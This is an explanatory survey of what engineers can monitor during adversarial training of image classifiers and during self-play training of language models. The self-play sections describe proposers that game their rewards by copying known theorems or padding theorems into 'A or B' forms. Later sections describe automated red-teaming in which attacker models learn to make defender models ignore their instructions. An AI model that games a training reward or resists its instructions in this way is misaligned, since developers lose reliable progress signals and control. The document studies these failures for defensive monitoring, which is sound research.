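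Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The losses it reached were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, which does not solve the inner problem exactly, but that training with PGD works well in practice. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) adds that methods based on the theorem need an accurate inner maximum, which generally cannot be obtained for problems of this type.

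As with a trained exploiter, the search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the measured loss can fall because the search has become less effective. Suppose that the loss on an image is 0.2 before any attack, 3 when the pixel values have changed by half the allowed amount, and 0.1 when they have changed by the full amount. FGSM makes the full change in one step and finds a loss of 0.1, but a search with smaller steps could find the peak of 3. Training against FGSM can produce models like this because it does nothing to lower the peak.

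### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that this failure can develop suddenly, and named it catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested each network with a much stronger attack, a 50-step PGD search from ten random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
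|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Two of these networks have no resistance to PGD, but their accuracy on unmodified images does not reveal this. During catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while the network kept resisting the attack it trained on. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a run in which accuracy under the training attack, FGSM, even jumped at about epoch 13, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

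Wong and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of variety in the attacks. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network learns to resist only those changes. The attacks that PGD found against collapsed networks tended to use intermediate values. A random start adds variety but doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained for longer with the recommended step size of 10/255. The network eventually collapsed, and they had to reduce the step to 7/255.

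Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and they stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. The two settings that had ended at zero accuracy under PGD then reached 38.86% and 40.38%, but accuracy on unmodified images was only about 71% because training had stopped early.

### Explanations and remedies since 2025

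Several recent papers look for earlier signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies "abnormal adversarial examples", where the attack step lowers the loss it should raise, as in the example where the loss fell from 0.2 to 0.1. A few appear before the collapse, and the paper proposes penalizing them during training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a learned response. On this view, the network learns to recognize the training attack instead of resisting attacks in general. *SORA* (2026) uses the curvature of the loss to change the attack itself.

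Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in more detail by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

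Pan also kept a moving average of the parameters, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse. He then tested networks at points along the straight line from the average to the current parameters. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The gradient of the training loss therefore barely pushed the network back towards the robust parameters.

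Pan's remedy is to reset the parameters to their moving average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 percentage points below its best value. He chose this threshold because healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. He combined the reset with a training method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it.

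The evidence for the reset is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. That run ended with 50.61% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the parameters collapse and the average eventually does too.

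### Robust overfitting

Even with a better search, the loss under attack can keep falling on training images while accuracy under the same attack gets worse on test images. Rice and colleagues found this when they trained networks against PGD, and they call it robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, test error under attack fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the step size dropped at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by epoch 200.

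| Dataset | ε | Best error under attack | Final error under attack | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The best error is the lowest at any checkpoint, while the final error is an average over the last five epochs, so some of each gap between them comes from picking a lucky checkpoint. This matters most for ImageNet, where the final error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points. On CIFAR-10, the final error varied by about 0.4 points, which is much smaller than the gap.

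In robust overfitting, the training loss falls as it should, but the gains in robustness do not generalize to new images. An engineer can detect this by running the training attack on new images, whereas detecting catastrophic overfitting takes a stronger attack but can be done on the training images. Accuracy on unmodified images again does not reveal the problem, because in the CIFAR-10 run it improved slightly between the best and final checkpoints.

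Engineers can use held-out images to decide when to stop training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on them under attack. Its error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run. This run used a smaller network than the one in the table. None of the other remedies they tried, including penalties on large weights and altered training images, did better on its own than early stopping. Early stopping also made models trained with plain PGD about as robust as those trained with newer algorithms, so some of the newer algorithms' apparent progress had come from choosing a good checkpoint.

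### Fixed attack suites

Engineers therefore track accuracy on held-out images under an attack that is stronger than the training attack and stays the same throughout the run. In the benchmark Pan uses, a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch determines which checkpoint to keep. The chosen network is then tested on the full test set with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

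Testing with a weak attack can be worse than not testing. During the collapse Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under the ten-step version collapsed. Even a long PGD search can change the ranking of methods, as these CIFAR-10 results from Pan's comparison show. LIET and NuAT are earlier methods for fast adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
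|---|---|---|
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| Pan's method | 54.63% | 50.45% |

LIET is ahead by more than a point under PGD but comes last under AutoAttack. The differences under AutoAttack are small, and each method's results vary by about 0.2 points between runs.

A fixed suite of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it can miss attacks that would succeed. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. If a suite breaks 50 of 100 images and a perfect attacker would break 60, measured accuracy is 50% and true robust accuracy is 40%. The bound applies only to the images tested and the changes the engineer allowed. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, chance can move the result by about 3 points in either direction. If the engineer didn't allow rotations, the result doesn't show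 how the network would handle a rotated image.

For small networks, researchers can measure the gap between the bound and the true robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimization method, to find the true robust accuracy of two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, the network trained with FGSM scored 97.5% under PGD, and its true robust accuracy was 96.8%. The figures for the network trained with PGD were 97.7% and 96.7%. The calculation was too slow at ε = 0.3 and infeasible for networks trained on larger datasets such as CIFAR-10.

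## What can be monitored when language models train by self-play?

Language models can also train against opponents that learn. In proposer–solver training, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. In attacker–defender training, an attacker writes inputs meant to make a defender misbehave, and the defender learns to resist them. In both, each side's reward depends on what the other does.

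### Rewards for proposing and solving

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a task, a common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, with no reward when s is 0 or 1. This encourages tasks that are hard but not impossible. However, the reward can rise because the tasks got better, because they became confusing, or because the solver got worse. The solver's success rate is also hard to interpret, since harder tasks lower it even if the solver is improving.

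When the solver's reward is s and the proposer's is 1 − s, any increase in one reward lowers the other by the same amount. If the solver and proposer are separate models, their combined update is then not the gradient of any function, as in a GAN.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to how much a solver learns from a task. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills. Its method rewards the proposer for tasks that should help the solver with a set of reference problems. To first order, a small gradient step on a task lowers the reference loss in proportion to the inner product of the task's gradient and the reference gradient. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between these gradients, so it estimates whether training on the task would lower the solver's loss on the reference problems.

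This reward can fail too. In one experiment the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By iteration 75, near copies made up 96% of the eligible proposals, whereas under the ordinary difficulty reward they fell below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

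### Agreement on wrong answers

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters that acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. As solver, it predicts what the program will print. The experiments vary two parts of the training separately:

- The data gate controls which tasks enter the training pool. The strict gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. With the gate off, every readable task gets in.
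- The solver's reward controls how the model learns from the tasks in the pool. A grounded reward compares each answer with the program's real output. An intrinsic reward uses only agreement. The solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 answers that match it.

In a simplified model, the average agreement reward never falls during training, even when accuracy does. Suppose that on one fixed task the solver gives the right answer with probability 0.45 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.55. In a large group of sampled answers, each answer's expected reward equals its probability. If the probabilities follow replicator dynamics, this is the case in which each type benefits only from its own kind. The average reward then rises from 0.505 to 1 as the wrong answer takes over, and accuracy falls from 0.45 to 0.

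Pu and colleagues therefore track the agreement reward minus the share of correct answers. In the example, this gap grows from 0.055 to 1. The solver then cannot recover, because the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If all 16 answers match, each reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the task.

The table shows accuracy on held-out problems at the end of training. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy. To compute that accuracy, the solver's answers are compared with either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed. The last column is for a second task, which uses a small artificial language instead of Python.

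| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
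| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the gate on, the model learned Python under all three reward combinations, even when the solver's reward did not depend on the correct answer. With the gate off, all four Python runs ended near zero. In the two agreement runs, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the answers were almost unanimous and almost always wrong.

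The two ungated runs that rewarded real outputs failed for a different reason. The pool filled with programs whose output can vary between executions, for example because it depends on a random ordering. A correct prediction for one execution could then be wrong for another.

The small language rules out such programs, because every expression has exactly one integer value. In that language, the ungated runs that rewarded real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, while the agreement runs fell below it. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a gate. This holds for Python, but in the small language the real-output reward prevented collapse without one, though the solver didn't improve. The test for the small language has 150 problems, so chance can move a result by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The rise from 0.53 to about 0.6 is therefore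 weak evidence of learning, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance.

Surprisingly, among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the run that scored the proposer against real outputs collapsed faster than the run that used claimed outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer with access to the real outputs writes cleaner programs, and the solver reaches a consensus on these more quickly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gate admits only clean programs and the gated runs did not collapse.

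### Which measurements revealed the collapse

In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues let the gate admit programs that failed the check, each with a fixed probability called the leak rate. They used agreement as the solver's reward, trained at seven leak rates, and compared three measurements from late in training.

The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16 with no leak and already 0.44 at a leak rate of 5%. Accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

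An average over several kinds of problem hid this failure. At a leak rate of 40% the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, because it included easier problems and problems unlike the training tasks. It fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%. The gap was the most sensitive of the three measurements. However, each leak rate had its own run, so the experiment doesn't show how early in a run each measurement would give a warning. Measuring the gap also requires the real outputs, which an engineer can get by running the programs, even if the reward doesn't use them.

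Another run gives reason to doubt that these thresholds are precise. It used the strict gate for 150 steps and then a leak rate of 5%. At step 450 its held-out accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a run that kept the strict gate, even though the same leak rate did almost no damage when it applied from the start. Either changing the gate late is more harmful or results vary a lot between runs. Pu and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, which could help distinguish these explanations.

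Counting the tasks that enter the pool is not a reliable way to monitor training. With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified late in training, and learning stalled as the solver ran out of new problems. The share that qualified was higher at high leak rates, but only in runs that had already collapsed.

### Labels without an outside check

For many questions, no program can produce the right answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero, an earlier self-play system in which the model writes both the questions and the answers it trains on. Label accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is an obvious measurement for such a system.

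*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) tracks label accuracy for a related method, in which a model labels existing problems and then trains on a selection of them. Over three rounds, label accuracy rose steadily, and so did the share of problems on which the model's repeated answers agreed. Unlike in the runs that collapsed, agreement was a good guide to accuracy, but the researchers could only know this by checking the labels against correct answers, which a system that starts without any data doesn't have.

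Label accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the questions, which a proposer can change. Suppose a solver correctly labels 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard, so its label accuracy is 82%. After training, it correctly labels 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, but four fifths of the questions are now hard. Label accuracy falls to 67%, although the solver has improved on both kinds. The fall is still bad for the next round, because a third of the training labels are wrong. Label accuracy therefore measures the quality of the training data, while measuring the solver's ability requires a fixed set of questions.

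### A fixed set of theorems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures progress on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. The solver, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, a proposer writes an easier, related one for practice. A third model, the guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the practice theorem is. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

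The main progress measure is the share of theorems that the solver has proved at least once during the run. This share can't fall, but it can rise without any learning. If the solver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem at each attempt, it has about an 80% chance of proving it at least once in 200 rounds of eight attempts. Bailey and colleagues therefore compare self-play with repeated attempts by an untrained model and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. They also track the share of theorems that the current solver can prove in eight attempts. This share could fall if the solver lost earlier skills, but it rose steadily.

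They estimate, from curves fitted to the results, that self-play would eventually prove 7% more theorems than reinforcement learning alone. They also report that after 200 rounds the solver had proved more theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. That comparison favours self-play, since the solver, a smaller model, had up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem.

Counting the practice theorems that the solver can learn from can mislead researchers about its progress. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer produced far more of these theorems, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems. Over 80% of the practice theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The compiler accepted only valid proofs throughout, but it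 couldn't check whether the theorems were worth proving. The estimated long-run success rate was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. This difference is small, given that the estimates varied by 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data, though the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

### Solver entropy

If the solver's entropy falls too far, so that its outputs become predictable, the proposer may have nothing left to learn from. Suppose the solver succeeds in half of its attempts. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, eight attempts at a problem include both successes and failures more than 99% of the time. But if the solver always writes the same proof for a given problem, it succeeds all eight times on half the problems and fails all eight times on the rest. The average success rate is 50% in both cases, but in the second the proposer earns no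 reward because every problem is either too easy or impossible.

Bailey and colleagues saw this happen with CISPO, a widely used type of training objective that compares answers within a group. The solver's entropy collapsed, its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. Self-play then did no better in the long run than CISPO without a proposer. When they instead trained the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, its entropy stayed stable and the proposer kept learning.

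However, steady entropy does not show that the solver is improving, because a model that gives random answers also has high entropy. Entropy can also be low because the solver consistently gives the correct answer to each question. Engineers therefore need to measure accuracy as well, to distinguish a competent solver from one that repeats the same mistake.

### Attackers and defenders

An attacker's reward is usually its success rate, which is as hard to interpret as a win rate in self-play. These invented figures show how often each attacker would succeed against each defender:

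| | Early defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 40% | 5% |
| Late attacker | 85% | 40% |

During training, the engineer sees only how the two sides perform against each other at the same stage, first early and then late, so the curve starts and ends at 40%. Playing saved checkpoints from different stages against one another shows that both sides have improved a great deal.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play training at OpenAI in which an attacker learns to write text that gets a defender to ignore its instructions. In experiments smaller than the main GPT-Red run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. The defender could therefore have improved when the rate dipped, and had not necessarily got worse when it recovered.

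The defender's robustness on held-out tests was easier to interpret. Wallace and colleagues report "roughly monotonic" improvement during training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against attackers that did not learn, including some that could try out attacks on the defender before choosing one. Like any fixed attack suite, these tests cannot rule out that other attacks would succeed.

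For the attackers, Wallace and colleagues compared checkpoints from across the run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, which is historical progress. When the researchers instead trained attackers against a fixed defender, the attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one kind of attack. The paper describes this result but gives no data for it.

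In preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single learning defender often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. When an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed against others. This shows the attacker adapted to its opponents, but its attacks on any single defender may still have been very similar.

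OpenAI developed the models, designed the tests and ran the evaluation, so these findings need independent confirmation. The experiments show that a developer can track the defender's robustness with a fairly steady measure while the training success rate fluctuates.

### Attackers that lose variety

An attacker can become more successful while its attacks become more alike. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured success and diversity in three runs with open models. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and a separate model turned each attack into a vector. Diversity is the average distance between the vectors for the same request, divided by its value before training. A diversity of 0.75 means the average distance has fallen by a quarter.

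The table shows the results after 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the defender. The success rate is the share of requests on which the first attack succeeds against the original defender, which is used throughout so that checkpoints are comparable.

| Run | Diversity | Diversity, adjusted for length | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
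| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

Adjusting for length matters because longer attacks tend to be closer together by this measure. The attacks grew longer during training, which explains part of the apparent loss of diversity. A single reading can also be misleading because diversity fluctuated. It first rose to 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another, and in the first run it later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Tava decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are.

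The choice of success rate also matters. By the end of all three runs, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded for every request. This rate had reached 100% and could no longer measure progress, but the success rate of the first attack still could.

In a follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions of the training, with one run each:

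| Training | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | Diversity after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both learn, attacker at half the learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The early results fit OpenAI's observation that attackers produce less varied attacks when they train against a fixed defender. But by the end, the attacker training against a learning defender had lost about as much variety as the one facing a fixed defender, so updating the defender seems to delay the loss without preventing it. The smaller learning rate also delayed it, partly because that attacker took longer to become successful.

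The narrowing probably starts with the reward, which depends only on success. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of valid attacks. Training makes attacks like the successful ones more common, and nothing in the reward restores the lost variety. Natural selection among types with constant fitnesses reduces variance in the same way. Tava notes that testing this explanation properly would require changing the reward.

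Attack success and diversity need not change at the same time. After eight updates of the run in which both sides learned, at least one of eight attacks succeeded for 92% of requests, but diversity was still 1.1. It fell below 0.75 only after 16 updates. An engineer who stopped measuring diversity once the attacker succeeded would have missed the decline.

Different measures of variety can also give different results. A measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline, even though more than 80% of the training attacks late in the same run began with the same four words. In one of the earlier runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across broad types, while attacks of the same type became more similar. An engineer has to choose what kind of variety the defender needs before deciding that variety has fallen.

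### Core War

Loss of variety isn't always a sign of failure. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs compete inside a simulated computer. A program wins by making the others crash and being the last one running. The language model writes and modifies programs, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best ones of each behavioural type. In each round, the algorithm searches for a program that defeats all the winners of earlier rounds, which stay unchanged.

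As this archive of past winners grows, each addition changes the objective less. The newest opponent is one of two in round 2 but one of 100 in round 100. Training therefore becomes more like optimizing a fixed function, though the objective still measures success only against programs from the same run.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the winners were good in general by running them against held-out programs written by people. Winners from later rounds did better. This is evidence of global as well as historical progress, although human programmers may also have overlooked some strategies.

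Scores depend heavily on how results are combined. In one comparison, programs that each evolved for only one round together beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs (96%), but any single evolved program beat only about 28%. The collective figure counts an opponent if at least one evolved program beats or ties with it, so a set of narrow specialists can score highly. The individual figure is more relevant to an engineer who will deploy a single program.

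Over many rounds, winners from independent runs also became more alike in their behaviour. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a strategy that works against most opponents. This is a loss of diversity across separate runs, whereas Tava measured the variety of one attacker's output. Convergence is harmless if the aim is to find one strong program, but an attacker needs variety to expose a defender to many kinds of failure.

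Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict generality from a program's source code, without playing any matches. Their predictor explained 46% of the variation among programs it had not seen. It could help discard weak candidates with little compute, but a progress curve based on it would miss more than half of the variation.

### Comparing the signals

No single signal detects all of these failures:

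| Signal | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Whether skills carry over to tasks or opponents outside training | A broad average can hide the collapse of one skill, and a fixed test misses new weaknesses |
| Ground-truth checks | Agreement on wrong answers, and false labels | Correct answers may be to useless or ambiguous tasks |
| Diversity | An attacker or proposer that repeats itself | The result depends on the measure and on text length, and variety can fall for good reasons |
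| Entropy | A solver whose fixed answers leave the proposer without a reward | Random answers have high entropy, and a solver that is always right can have low entropy |

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves. They rank the signals these systems use from formal verifiers, the most reliable, down to a model's own assessment of its work, and argue that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from systems with the most reliable signals. The theorem-proving results qualify this argument, because a formal verifier gives excellent evidence that a proof is correct, but the engineer still needs a fixed set of target theorems to measure whether the model is making progress.

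Some of these signals take more work to measure than others. Entropy is easy to estimate because training already produces the necessary probabilities. Measuring diversity requires a batch of outputs and a model to compare them. Ground-truth checks are easy when a computer can run the program or check the proof, but otherwise may need human experts. Held-out tests can take a lot of compute if each one involves a long task, and a test stops being held out once engineers use its results to choose what to train on. Training a new attacker takes even more compute, and its success gives only a lower bound on the defender's weakness. An engineer can therefore record entropy at every step, check samples of answers and their diversity at regular intervals, and save the most demanding tests for selected checkpoints.
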